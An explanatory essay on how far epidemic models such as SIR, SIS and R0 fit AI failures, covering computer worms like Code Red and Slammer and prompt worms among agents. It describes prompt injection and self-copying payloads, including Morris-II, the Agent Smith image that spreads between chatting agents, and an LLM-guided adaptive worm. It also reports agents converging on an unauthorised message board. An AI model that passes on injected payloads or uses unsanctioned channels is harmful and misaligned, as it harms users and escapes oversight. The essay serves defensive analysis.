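# Epidemiological metaphors in AI safety and where they mislead

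## What does an epidemic model assume?

AI safety researchers often describe AI failures in the language of infectious disease. They write about prompts that infect one AI system after another, bad habits that models catch from each other during training, misconduct that spreads through a group of systems like an outbreak, and ways to make such groups immune. Sometimes these terms are only figures of speech, but researchers who also use equations to compute transmission rates and thresholds are assuming much more.

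Researchers have applied the mathematics of epidemiology, the study of how disease moves through populations, to other subjects before. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) traces disease modelling back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1760 and lists power blackouts, memes and social norms among the things that people have since described with similar equations. The paper justifies this on the grounds that quite different mechanisms often lead to the same mathematics. They don't always, so one has to know what the equations assume to tell whether an AI failure spreads as measles does or is only described in similar words.

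### Agents, contexts and hostile text

Most of the AI systems at issue run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so ten thousand simultaneous conversations with it all use them. Each conversation has its own context, which is the text the model is currently reading. This includes the model's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened.

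A sentence in the context can change how a model behaves in that conversation, but the change usually disappears with the context. A change to the weights lasts and affects every copy that runs on them. One model's output can also shape another model's weights, as in distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a "student" model learning to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. People use disease language both for text that passes between contexts and for tendencies that pass into weights, and there is no reason to expect one epidemic model to fit both.

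An agent is a language model that acts through tools, often over many steps. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the ability to create files, take actions on the web and delegate tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Delegation matters most for contagion because it routinely puts one agent's output into another agent's context.

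Two kinds of attack exploit the context. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training should prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it as an attack by the system's own user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The attacker need not interact with the agent directly. The attack works because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted material together, as text, and may follow the wrong part.

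If the hidden instructions also make the agent pass them on, the result is a prompt worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, Morris-II, in which an email assistant stores a hostile message, later retrieves it, and writes it into new mail that other assistants will read. The demonstration was run in a controlled setting, and nobody had seen the worm spread on public email. The text, image or instruction that spreads is called the payload. The first case is called the seed, whether an attacker planted it or it arose by itself.

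### The SIR and SIS models

The standard epidemic model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, sorts a population of fixed size N into three compartments. S is the number of susceptible people, who can catch the disease. I is the number of infected people, who can pass it on. R is the number of recovered people, who can no longer catch it or pass it on, plus the number who have died.

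People move between compartments in only two ways. Recovery happens to each infected person at a constant rate γ, whatever anyone else is doing, so that a case lasts 1/γ days on average. Infection requires another person. In a fully susceptible population each infected person infects others at a rate β per day, which is the number of contacts per day multiplied by the chance that a contact transmits the disease. Once only a share S/N of the population is still susceptible, the rest of those contacts go to waste and the rate drops to βS/N. In the form that *Toward Standardizing a Lexicon of Infectious Disease Modeling Terms* gives, the equations are:

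dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

This is the SIR model. The SIS model has no third compartment. People who recover become susceptible again, so the flow γI out of I returns to S. An SIR epidemic always ends because it depletes the supply of susceptible people, whereas an SIS epidemic can continue indefinitely.

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation simplifies to dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I. Cases grow exponentially if β is larger than γ and decline if it is smaller. One case infects β people per day for 1/γ days, or β/γ people in total. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes in a population where nobody is yet affected or immune. (The R in R0 is unrelated to the R for recovered.) β is larger than γ exactly when R0 is above 1, the epidemic threshold. An outbreak can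 grow above this threshold, while below it each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the chain dies out.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, an illness lasts four days on average, so γ = 0.25. Everyone meets ten others a day, and one meeting in twenty transmits the illness, so β = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Then R0 = 0.5/0.25 = 2, and early on the number of cases doubles about every 2.8 days. If recovery brings immunity, the epidemic peaks when half the town is still susceptible, with about 153 people ill, and it ends after roughly 800 of the 1,000 have caught the illness. If recovery brings no immunity, the number of people ill instead levels off at 500.

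If people wash their hands and only one meeting in fifty transmits the disease, R0 falls to 0.8. A single case then leads on average to 0.8 further cases, those to 0.64, and so on, for a total of five cases including the first. Cutting the chance of transmission per contact by 60% has reduced an epidemic of 800 to a cluster of five. People who think about defences focus so much on the threshold because a modest improvement near it can have a very large effect.

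The equations track averages, though, and a real outbreak starts with a few cases, so chance can end it early. With R0 = 2, the first patient in the town will either recover before infecting anyone (probability 1/3) or infect somebody first (2/3). If the patient infects somebody, there are two patients, and both of their chains of infection must die out for the outbreak to fail. If q is the probability that the outbreak fails, then q = 1/3 + (2/3)q², and the relevant solution is q = 1/2. Half of all introductions therefore die out, even with R0 well above the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that R0 > 1 is necessary for an outbreak but does not guarantee one, and that the classical results describe real systems well only when the population is very large. An experiment with six agents is far from that limit, and a chain that dies out in it is weak evidence that R0 was below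 1.

### What the equations take for granted

An epidemic model needs hosts that can be counted to have a population size, N. People are easy to count. For AI systems, the host could be the model, the agent or the session (one run of an agent with its own context), and the choice changes every number that follows. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, models misbehaving agents as an epidemic and treats each session as a host. There is a sound reason for this, since two sessions on the same weights can be in different states at the same time, one behaving normally and the other following a hostile plan. But the basic SIR model holds N fixed and ignores births and deaths, whereas a program can start a thousand sessions in one minute and delete them in the next.

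Contacts need a definition too, because β contains a contact rate. In epidemiology, a contact is an occasion on which the disease could pass. For agents, the natural counterpart is one agent taking in what another has produced. Wu and colleagues distinguish a contact from an available channel and from a case, both of which are easy to confuse with it. A shared folder is an available channel, but no contact occurs unless the second agent opens it. An agent that reads the hostile text and ignores it has had a contact but is not a case. The chance that an exposed agent takes up the payload is the adoption probability, which corresponds to the one-in-twenty chance in the town.

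The model also assumes that something passes from case to case. In the term βSI/N, infected hosts turn susceptible hosts into infected hosts that can infect others in turn. An agent that obeys an injected instruction but produces nothing that would affect the next reader is a victim, but in the model's terms it is a dead-end host. If all the victims are like this, R0 is zero no matter how many there are.

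The equations also assume that exposures act independently, so earlier contacts with infected people do not change the risk from the next one. If each exposure carries a 5% risk of infection, ten exposures carry a risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Wu and colleagues use this kind of approximation to compute the chance that one misbehaving session affects at least one of its neighbours. The assumption fails when a recipient changes only after several sources reinforce one another, a pattern known as complex contagion. It also fails in the opposite direction, if an agent that has refused a request once becomes more likely to refuse it again.

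The SIR equations assume roughly even mixing, so that anyone may meet anyone and every infected person has the same prospects of infecting others. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues devote most of their review to what happens otherwise, because real networks tend to have a few hubs with very many connections, while most members have few. In some networks, R0 can even be above the threshold without a large outbreak being possible. Suppose people stand in a long line, each in contact only with their immediate neighbours. The first case can infect two people, so if the disease is highly transmissible, the average number of cases it causes may be close to two. Every later case can infect only one, since the neighbour on the other side has already had the disease. Unless transmission is certain, it will eventually fail in both directions, and the outbreak will end however long the line is. A pipeline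 of agents, each handing its work to the next, has much the same shape.

Finally, the modeller must know whether recovery gives immunity, and for how long. In the town, with the same β and γ, the epidemic ended only if people became immune. In other versions of the model, immunity wears off. Wu and colleagues assume that sessions gain no permanent immunity. A session may correct itself, or an operator may reset it, and after a reset it is as susceptible as before. They also count sessions that an operator has quarantined as "recovered", which is reasonable but means that a large recovered compartment does not show that agents are good at correcting themselves.

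No human disease meets all of these conditions exactly. Epidemiologists can still use the equations because they have a fair idea of which conditions fail and have built variants for most of the failures, such as models with networks, age groups, or an incubation period. So a violated assumption does not by itself discredit an epidemic model of AI agents, but it is a reason to ask whether anyone has checked how much the violation matters.

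### R0 belongs to a population

R0 describes a pathogen in a particular population at a particular time, though popular writing tends to treat it as a property of the pathogen alone. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) argues against that treatment. It breaks R0 down into how long a person stays contagious, how likely a contact is to transmit, and how often contacts occur. Even if biology fixed the first two, the rate of contact would depend on how people live, and would change with crowding, season and social customs.

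Estimates of R0 for measles vary widely. Textbooks usually give 12 to 18, a range that Delamater and colleagues trace to data from the United States in 1912–1928 and from England and Wales in 1944–1979. They also cite a 2017 review that found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3. Some of that spread comes from differences in method, but a more than fifty-fold range for one of the best-studied diseases is a reason for caution in applying an R0 from one setting to another.

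Suppose agents adopt a certain payload on one contact in fifty. In a company where an affected session reaches ten others before somebody resets it, R0 is 0.2 and the payload dies out. With the same payload and model in a company where an affected session reaches a hundred others, R0 is 2. Wu and colleagues therefore treat R0 as something to estimate for each deployment, and they warn against taking it from a benchmark that exposes one agent at a time. A claim that a prompt "has an R0 of 2" is incomplete without a description of the population.

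Delamater and colleagues correct two further misreadings of R0. The first is that R0 is a rate. It is the number of new cases per case and has no unit of time, so an illness with β and γ both ten times smaller than in the town would also have an R0 of 2 and reach 800 people, but ten times more slowly. For software, where a generation of cases may take seconds or weeks, R0 therefore omits what a defender most wants to know, which is how fast the infection spreads. The second misreading is that vaccination lowers R0, which is defined for a population with no immunity. Vaccination instead lowers the effective reproduction number, the number of new cases per case in the population as it actually is. The herd immunity threshold is the immune share of the population at which this number falls to 1.

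Even specialists struggle to measure R0 consistently. Hardly anyone observes an epidemic from its first case, so researchers nearly always estimate R0 afterwards from a model. *The Failure of R0* argues that few of the methods for doing this agree with each other and that few of them yield the average number of secondary cases. Breban, Vardavas and Blower (2007), in *Theory versus Data*, calculated that average directly and found that it need not mark the epidemic threshold, the same problem that the line of neighbours illustrates. Operators of AI agents can log every message and rerun the same outbreak as often as they like, so in principle R0 should be easier to measure among agents than among patients.

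### From analogy to test

An epidemic model of AI agents is an argument by analogy, and philosophers have a method for analyzing such arguments. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed listing the features of the familiar domain in one column and those of the domain in question in another. Each row is then part of the positive, negative or neutral analogy. The positive analogy consists of known similarities, and the negative analogy of known differences. The neutral analogy consists of whatever is true of the familiar domain but still unsettled for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) credits the columns to Hesse and the three terms to John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

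For a prompt worm among agents, the table might begin like this:

| Infectious disease | Agents that exchange messages | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The pathogen multiplies in the host | The agent reproduces the payload in its output | Positive |
| Infection requires exposure | The agent must take the payload into its context | Positive |
| Each host has a body of its own | Many sessions run on the same weights | Negative |
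| Recovery often leaves immunity | A reset session is as susceptible as before | Negative |
| Repeated exposures act roughly independently | Unsettled | Neutral |
| Contact rates are steady enough to estimate | Unsettled | Neutral |

The neutral rows make an analogy useful because they suggest what to measure next. But the analogy can mislead if people fill in those rows from the left-hand column without checking.

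Two things can have many similarities without one being a good guide to the other. Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, which are resemblances between the two things compared, from vertical relations, which are the causal connections within each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets may harbour life because they too orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. These similarities are real, but turning on an axis does little to bring life about. Engineers, by contrast, once predicted the stresses in a twisted structure from the flow of water through pipes, and could carry over actual numbers because the same equations govern both. Comparisons between AI and epidemics can be of either kind. A rising curve of cases is a horizontal resemblance, and processes with very different causes can produce one.

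A misleading analogy can send research in the wrong direction. Some nineteenth-century physicists took atoms to be like tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum mechanics eventually gave a quite different explanation. The failure of that analogy at least became clear, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns of misleading analogies that become entrenched, as researchers keep producing data to fit them.

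An epidemic metaphor fits AI only if one case causes another by passing something on at a contact, as in the SIR model. Each of these conditions can fail separately, so for any claim of contagion we can ask whether one case caused another, whether something was passed on, and whether that happened at a contact.

An epidemic model needs a count of cases, and counting them requires a way to tell whether the same thing has turned up in a second system. For a prompt worm, one can compare the text in the first system with the text that arrived in the second. It is much less clear what would count as the same "persona" or "bad attitude" in both.

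In an epidemic model, a contact has to be an event that an observer could log, and it must be able to occur without producing a new case. If every contact produced a case by definition, the adoption probability would always be 1, and the model couldn't explain why some agents become cases and others don't.

An epidemic model assumes that the later cases would not have occurred without the earlier ones. When forty guests at a wedding fall ill after eating the same fish, the cases cluster in time and among people who know each other, and their epidemic curve might look convincing. But no guest infected another, so isolating the first to fall ill would not have protected the rest. AI systems are unusually prone to this kind of outbreak because so many of them share weights, instructions and tasks. Wu and colleagues discuss reports that OpenAI agents on separate assignments had converged on one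 unauthorised message board. The agents may have told each other about it through an unnoticed channel. They may also have received common inputs, found the board independently, or picked up its location from the public web, and Wu and colleagues say that the convergence alone cannot decide between these explanations. Running the same agents again with the suspected channel closed would test whether it was responsible. If the later cases disappear, the agents were passing something through the channel. If the cases still occur, the remedy is to fix whatever the agents have in common rather than to quarantine them.

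## How well did epidemic models describe computer worms?

Researchers tested the epidemic analogy on computer viruses and worms for years before anyone applied it to language models. They had real outbreaks to study, some with good data, and could often tell why a model fitted or failed.

The computing term "worm" comes from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center described worms they had written. These did harmless jobs such as posting announcements, as Moore, Shannon and Brown recount in *Code-Red*, but researchers dropped the idea because a malfunction could do serious damage. Fred Cohen put "computer virus" into print in 1984 and credited the term to Leonard Adleman. A virus needs people to carry it, for instance on a disk lent to a colleague, whereas a worm copies itself across a network unaided.

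Journalists quickly adopted the language of epidemics. Time's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers* reported in 1988 that an electronic "disease" had reached "epidemic proportions", but also that nobody knew how far the programs had spread. That November, Robert T. Morris released the first malicious worm to cause widespread disruption, a 99-line program that stalled large computers across the United States. About six and a half hours later, somebody at Harvard posted a warning that there might be a virus loose on the internet.

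### Viruses on floppy disks

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published an epidemic model of computer viruses that dropped the assumption of even mixing. They placed the machines on a network, where a virus could spread only along the links. According to *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002), they tried a random graph, a two-dimensional grid and a tree-like hierarchy. The model was otherwise the SIS model, in which a cleaned machine could catch the virus again.

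White, Kephart and Chess (1995) summarise this work in *Computer Viruses*. They call β the virus's birth rate and γ its death rate, and find the usual threshold where the two are equal. How fast the virus spreads also depends on the layout of the network. On a grid where each machine swaps disks only with its neighbours, those in the middle of an infected patch have no machines left to infect, so all new cases come from the edge. When people share software locally, the models therefore predict that infections grow slowly, sometimes almost linearly, instead of repeatedly doubling.

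The IBM group monitored several hundred thousand PCs for six years and found that real viruses did spread slowly, taking months or years to become widespread. Fewer than 10% of the known viruses for DOS, the PC operating system of the time, had turned up in any real incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. That is plausible, but it explains little unless one can estimate a virus's birth and death rates independently of whether it spread.

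The same records show how case counts can mislead. In early 1992 the press predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hundreds of thousands of hard disks, or even millions, on 6 March. Reports of virus incidents rose to unprecedented levels in the two weeks before that date because people had bought anti-virus software and were finding infections that had been there for days or weeks, most of them not Michelangelo. The viruses weren't spreading any faster. White and colleagues estimated that on 6 March Michelangelo destroyed data on about as many machines as ordinary hardware failures did.

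They also found that changes in the computing environment had more effect than anti-virus software on which viruses thrived worldwide. An early virus called Brain spread when people started their PCs from floppy disks. It declined once most PCs started from a hard disk, though the virus itself had not changed. The evidence for this decline is mostly anecdotal because it came before the group had good statistics.

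### Code Red

The best case for the epidemic equations came in July 2001 with Code Red, a worm that attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Its first version had a faulty random number generator, so every copy tried the same lists of internet addresses. It spread slowly because most of its attempts went to machines that were already infected or that it couldn't infect. On 19 July a second version appeared, nearly identical except that each copy chose its own random addresses. Moore and colleagues counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours. Both versions attacked the same flaw in the same servers, so comparing them came close to a controlled experiment on the contact pattern.

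Staniford (2001), in the mailing-list post *Code-Red*, offered a model within a day and called it "late night, hasty math". The worked-out version, by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, is the SIR model without recovery. Let a be the share of vulnerable servers that the worm has infected, and K the number of others that one infected server finds and infects per hour at the start. Later on the rate falls to K(1 − a), just as β falls to βS/N in the full SIR model. This gives

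da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the time at which half the servers have the worm. The solution is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out exponential and flattens as targets run out.

The data were hourly counts of probes reaching one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. The curve fitted them well with K = 1.8 per hour, T = 11.9 (just before noon US Central time), and a ceiling of 510,000 probes per hour.

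The fit was good because Code Red came unusually close to meeting the model's assumptions. It chose addresses at random from the whole internet, so any infected server could reach any vulnerable one (firewalls aside) and mixing was even. The internet's cables form a very uneven network, but their layout had little effect on which machines the worm contacted. The population was also large enough for random variation to average out. When Zou and colleagues simulated a worm of this kind among a million machines 100 times, the runs never differed by more than 0.23% of the population.

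Random scanning also made the outbreak easy to measure. Each copy of the worm had the same fixed chance of probing any particular site, so the number of probes at one site rose and fell in proportion to the number of infected machines worldwide. Epidemiologists can track hardly any human disease worldwide by observing a single town.

A good logistic fit cannot be used to estimate R0, however. The model has no recovery, so γ is zero and R0, which is β/γ, has no finite value. K measures only how fast the worm spread. The fit also could not test the epidemic threshold, because in this model any worm with K above zero eventually infects every vulnerable server.

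The parameters are also hard to interpret, despite the smooth curve. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC on 19 July, as programmed, and started again on 1 August, this time with a K of only about 0.7. Because K should be proportional to the number of vulnerable servers, Staniford and colleagues inferred that people had fixed slightly more than half of them in between. But Moore and colleagues checked samples of the machines infected in July and found only 32% patched before the worm came back and 64% afterwards. So the fall in K probably had causes besides patching, such as internet providers blocking the traffic.

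### Patches, congestion and bandwidth

During the last hours of 19 July the number of probes fell, although the worm was not yet due to stop. A logistic curve can level off but cannot fall. Zou and colleagues attributed the fall to two things the simple model omits: people were cleaning infected machines and patching healthy ones during the outbreak, and the worm's traffic was overloading some routers, which slowed the worm down.

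The standard SIR model can't represent either, because its β is constant and a patch takes a machine straight from susceptible to immune. Zou and colleagues added a flow of patched machines that speeds up as the outbreak grows and people hear about it, and they let the infection rate decline as

β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

With η = 3, the value they used, the rate has fallen to an eighth of its initial value when half of all machines are infectious.

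By 19:00 UTC, about 98% of vulnerable servers are infected in the logistic model and roughly 60% in the revised model. Nobody counted the vulnerable servers that were online that day, so the 60% is an output of the model. Zou and colleagues also say they chose the parameters to match the observed data, and a model with five adjustable parameters should fit better than one with two or three. Still, the observed fall in probe counts supports the paper's more general warning that a forecast from the logistic model will overestimate a worm's eventual spread. The early part of the curve, which is the part available when a forecast would be useful, looks much the same in both models.

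Even counting infected machines was difficult. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million internet addresses sending out the worm, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many providers periodically give a customer's machine a new address, so one infected machine could appear as several. Other machines shared an address and appeared as one. The number of active machines also rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, apparently because many were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. N therefore changed over time and was hard to observe, even though these hosts were physical objects, unlike the sessions of an AI agent.

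Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, ran into a physical limit. It also scanned at random, but it could send a complete copy of itself in a single packet without waiting for a reply. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, and at that rate it would take a little over two minutes to reach that number from a single machine.

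Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that the logistic curve fitted extremely well until about three minutes in, when the probe rate abruptly levelled out. The worm had run out of bandwidth, not targets, and each new copy was competing with existing ones for the same network connections. But in the term βSI/N, one infected host reduces another's contacts only by using up susceptible hosts. Agents that share a limited quota of computing could interfere with each other in the same way as the worm's copies.

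Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites blocked its traffic within the hour, which relieved the congestion but was far too late to limit the spread. Published figures for the speed of growth differ even for Code Red, the best-documented worm of its day. The same paper puts Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, while K = 1.8 implies an initial doubling time of 23 minutes.

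Email worms such as Melissa and Love Bug did not fit the assumption of even mixing. They sent themselves to addresses in each victim's address book, so they could reach only their victims' contacts. Those links often run one way. For example, a company's helpdesk may be in thousands of people's address books but have few of those people in its own. Zou and colleagues left such worms out of their model for this reason.

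### Networks without a threshold

By the late 1990s, the slow spread of computer viruses was a puzzle. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most strains disappeared quickly, but the survivors had typical lifetimes of six to 14 months, even though anti-virus software that could remove them was usually available within days or weeks. These survivors infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In a standard SIS model, a virus persists at such a low level only if its spreading rate is barely above the epidemic threshold, and it would be a strange coincidence for all of them to meet that condition.

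Their answer was that the viruses spread on a scale-free network, whose largest hubs have enormously many links. Let λ be the rate of infection along one link divided by the rate of recovery, and k the number of links that a machine has. A machine with many links is both more likely to catch the virus and able to pass it to more others, so its contribution grows with the square of k. From the paper's equations one can work out that the infection persists only if λ is above

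λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

which is the average number of links divided by the average of its square.

Suppose that 1,000 machines have ten links each. Then λc is 10/100, or 0.1. Now suppose that 990 of them have six links and the other ten have 406. The average is still ten, but the average square is 1,684, and λc drops to about 0.006. A virus seventeen times less infectious can now persist, thanks to 1% of the machines. In a scale-free network of the relevant kind, larger networks have ever larger hubs, so ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit and the threshold goes to zero. Any virus can then persist, however weakly it spreads. (It follows that protecting the hubs should help most, and Dezső and Barabási (2002), in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, showed that curing mainly hubs restores a threshold.)

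The result describes the limit of large network size, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani say that it holds "in sufficiently large networks". Any actual network has a largest hub, so ⟨k²⟩ is finite and the threshold λc is above zero. Their formula for the long-run share of machines infected, approximately 2e^(−1/(3λ)) in the network they simulated, gives 7% at λ = 0.1, 0.25% at λ = 0.05 and 0.003% at λ = 0.03. In a network of 10,000 machines, the last figure is an average of 0.3 infected machines, so in practice the virus would die out. The presence of hubs therefore does not show that a company with a few hundred agents has no epidemic threshold.

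The result also depends on the kind of network. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the usual threshold in networks where very large hubs are exponentially rare. Another objection is that the model lets a machine catch the same virus repeatedly, as the biologist Alun Lloyd, who had studied the same problem with Robert May, pointed out in eWeek's *Under the Microscope*. Zou and colleagues make a similar complaint about Kephart and White's model, because people who clean an infected machine often patch it too.

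It is less clear that uneven networks explained the slow spread. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani did not map the network the viruses travelled on. They inferred that it resembled the internet because different types of virus had similar survival curves, although some of those viruses moved on floppy disks. Kephart and White had already explained slow growth by a different mechanism, local sharing. Both models reproduce the same pattern, so choosing between them requires data on who was in contact with whom, and such data were scarce. Years later Yom-Tov, Levy and Rubin, in *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*, still described most work comparing malware with pathogens as theory and simulation.

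### A worm that adapts to its targets

These models differ in other ways, but "susceptible" means the same thing in all of them. A machine was susceptible to Code Red if it ran a certain program with a certain flaw. One could check this in advance, and a patch made the machine permanently immune, as a perfect vaccine would.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm that can spread between machines with no flaw in common, because it uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each one. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines of various kinds. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines (61.8%), and the longest chain of copies ran to seven generations.

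Those percentages are weak evidence of how far such a worm would spread elsewhere, because the researchers had given every machine common, real-world weaknesses, and 33 hosts are far too few for chance to average out as it did with Code Red. The study does show that one worm can spread through a mixed population of machines. That mix used to be a fair defence against worms with a fixed set of attacks.

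This worm is difficult to fit into an epidemic model because modellers can no longer list the machines in S beforehand. Whether a machine is susceptible depends on how capable the worm's language model is, how long the worm keeps trying and what it can find out. In the experiments, the worm used three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, so a machine can become susceptible even if nothing about it changes. Patching one flaw lowers the chance of infection by an unknown amount, whereas patching the flaw that Code Red used removed a machine from S. A modeller could replace the fixed compartment with a probability of infection for each machine, but would have to re-estimate those probabilities whenever the language model improved.

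This worm is guided by a language model, but it is still software that takes over computers. A prompt worm spreads through agents that are doing what they normally do, reading text and acting on it, so it doesn't need to take over a computer or exploit a flaw in the ordinary sense.

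## When does a self-copying prompt follow the epidemic equations?

The closest match between the epidemic equations and AI agents comes from a simulation in *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Up to a million agents chatted in pairs, and a planted image passed from one agent's memory to another's, spreading much as a standard epidemic model predicts. The model worked largely because of how the researchers set up the simulation, so their design is a good guide to when a self-copying payload behaves like a disease.

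### Random chats between agents

In most of the runs, every agent used LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that takes text and images as input. Each agent had a role to play, a record of its last few chats, and an album that held a fixed number of images. In each round, the software randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them up. A search tool chose an image from the questioner's album, and the questioner sent it to the answerer with a question. The answerer replied, and the software added the image to the answerer's album, removing the oldest image if the album was full.

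The payload was a single image, which could pass only from questioner to answerer. An agent with the image in its album was a carrier. A carrier showed symptoms only in rounds when it produced a harmful text that the researchers had chosen in advance. If c is the share of agents that are carriers, and α is the chance that a carrier shows symptoms in a given round, then the share with symptoms in that round is αc.

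The equation for c takes only a few steps. In any one chat, the probability that the questioner is a carrier and the answerer is not is c(1 − c). The answerer then becomes a carrier with probability β. There are half as many chats as agents, so new cases raise the share of carriers by βc(1 − c)/2 per round. Meanwhile each carrier loses the image with probability γ per round. Together these give

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

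This is the SIS model, since an agent that has lost the image can get it again. In the hypothetical town, β was a number of infections per day, but here it is the adoption probability. The factor of ½ is the contact rate, because a carrier asks the questions in only half of its chats.

While carriers are rare, the equation reduces to dc/dt ≈ (β/2 − γ)c. Each carrier passes the image to β/2 others per round and keeps it for 1/γ rounds on average, so R0 = β/(2γ) and the threshold is β = 2γ. Gu and colleagues propose using this threshold to test defences, because any defence that keeps β at or below 2γ will eventually eliminate the image. They leave open how to build one.

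Above the threshold, the share of carriers stops growing when new carriers only just replace those that lose the image. That happens when β(1 − c)/2 = γ, or

c = 1 − 2γ/β

which is the same as 1 − 1/R0. The number of agents that start with the image makes no difference to this level.

The size of the population has surprisingly little effect on how long the spread takes. Early growth is exponential at rate β/2 − γ, so going from one carrier to a given share of N agents takes a time that grows with the logarithm of N. The full formula for reaching a share c is

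T = 2/(β − 2γ) × [ln N + ln( c(β − 2γ) / (β − 2γ − cβ) )]

Gu and colleagues calculate that the image would take only about 14 more rounds to spread through a billion agents than through a million if every exposure succeeded and no agent ever lost the image.

### A worked example

If β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, four exposures in five succeed and a carrier keeps the image for ten rounds on average. Then R0 = 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the share of carriers levels off at 75%. If one agent in a million is a carrier at the start, the formula gives (2/0.6) × (13.8 + 0.4), or about 47 rounds, for the image to reach half of the population.

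The table shows what happens if β stays at 0.8 and agents lose the image faster:

| Chance of losing the image per round (γ) | R0 | Long-run share of carriers | Early doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 75% | 2.3 rounds |
| 0.2 | 2 | 50% | 3.5 rounds |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 25% | 6.9 rounds |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | No growth |

The figure of 47 rounds is a little too low. Computing the same example one round at a time gives about 53. Gu and colleagues treated the rounds as continuous time to get a formula they could solve, and continuous growth compounds faster.

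Both calculations also ignore randomness. In each round, the carrier has a 10% chance of losing the image and a 40% chance of passing it on. So if q is again the chance that an outbreak starting from one case fails, then q = (0.1 + 0.9q)(0.6 + 0.4q), and the relevant solution is q = 1/6. Even with an R0 of 4, one introduction in six would die out.

### How well did the simulation fit?

The formula fit well with 256 agents and one initial carrier. If every exposure succeeds and no agent loses the image, it predicts that 18% of agents will carry the image after eight rounds and 92% after 16. When the agents' chats were short and repetitive, 14% of agents showed symptoms in round 8 and 91% in round 16. When the instructions encouraged the agents to play their roles more fully, the shares fell to 10–12% in round 8 and 81–87% in round 16, but the image still reached nearly every agent by round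 24.

For comparison, Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who has to jailbreak each agent individually, one per round. This attacker can affect at most 32 of the 256 agents after 32 rounds. The number of affected agents grows linearly in this case, but exponentially when the prompt copies itself, because affected agents pass it on to others. This difference is the strongest reason for using epidemic language.

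The paper is best known for its run with a million agents, nearly all of which were showing symptoms after 27 to 31 rounds. In the figure caption, Gu and colleagues say this outbreak started from one randomly selected agent. But in describing the experiment, they say they put the image into the albums of 1,024 agents to save computation, so the starting share was 1/1,024.

A simple calculation supports the larger starting number. A carrier is the questioner in only half of its chats, so even with a perfect image the number of carriers grows by at most 50% per round on average. At that rate, one carrier would become about 288,000 after 31 rounds, little more than a quarter of the population, and reaching 99% of agents would take at least about 41 rounds. With a starting share of 1/1,024, a perfect image would reach 99% in 24 rounds, so the 27 to 31 rounds in the simulation are plausible for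 a slightly imperfect image.

Ten or fifteen extra rounds would matter little to a defender, so this correction does not undermine the main result. But it means the million-agent run skipped the stage at which an outbreak can die out by chance, which the 256-agent runs included.

### What the researchers built in

In the main simulations, all the agents had the same weights. Their names and personalities differed, but an image that worked on one was likely to work on the others, so a single β could describe them all. Gu and colleagues also tried a population in which half the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP. The image reached almost all of both halves, but the researchers had designed it for both models. The experiment shows that a mixed population is not automatically safe, but it does not show how far a payload would spread among models its maker had not prepared for.

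The software also mixed the agents as evenly as possible by reshuffling the pairs in every round. Any agent could meet any other, with no departments, project teams or access controls to separate them. This is why, in the formula, the time to reach every agent grows only with the logarithm of the population size, N. If each agent could talk only to a few fixed neighbours, as on Kephart and White's grid, that time would grow much faster with N.

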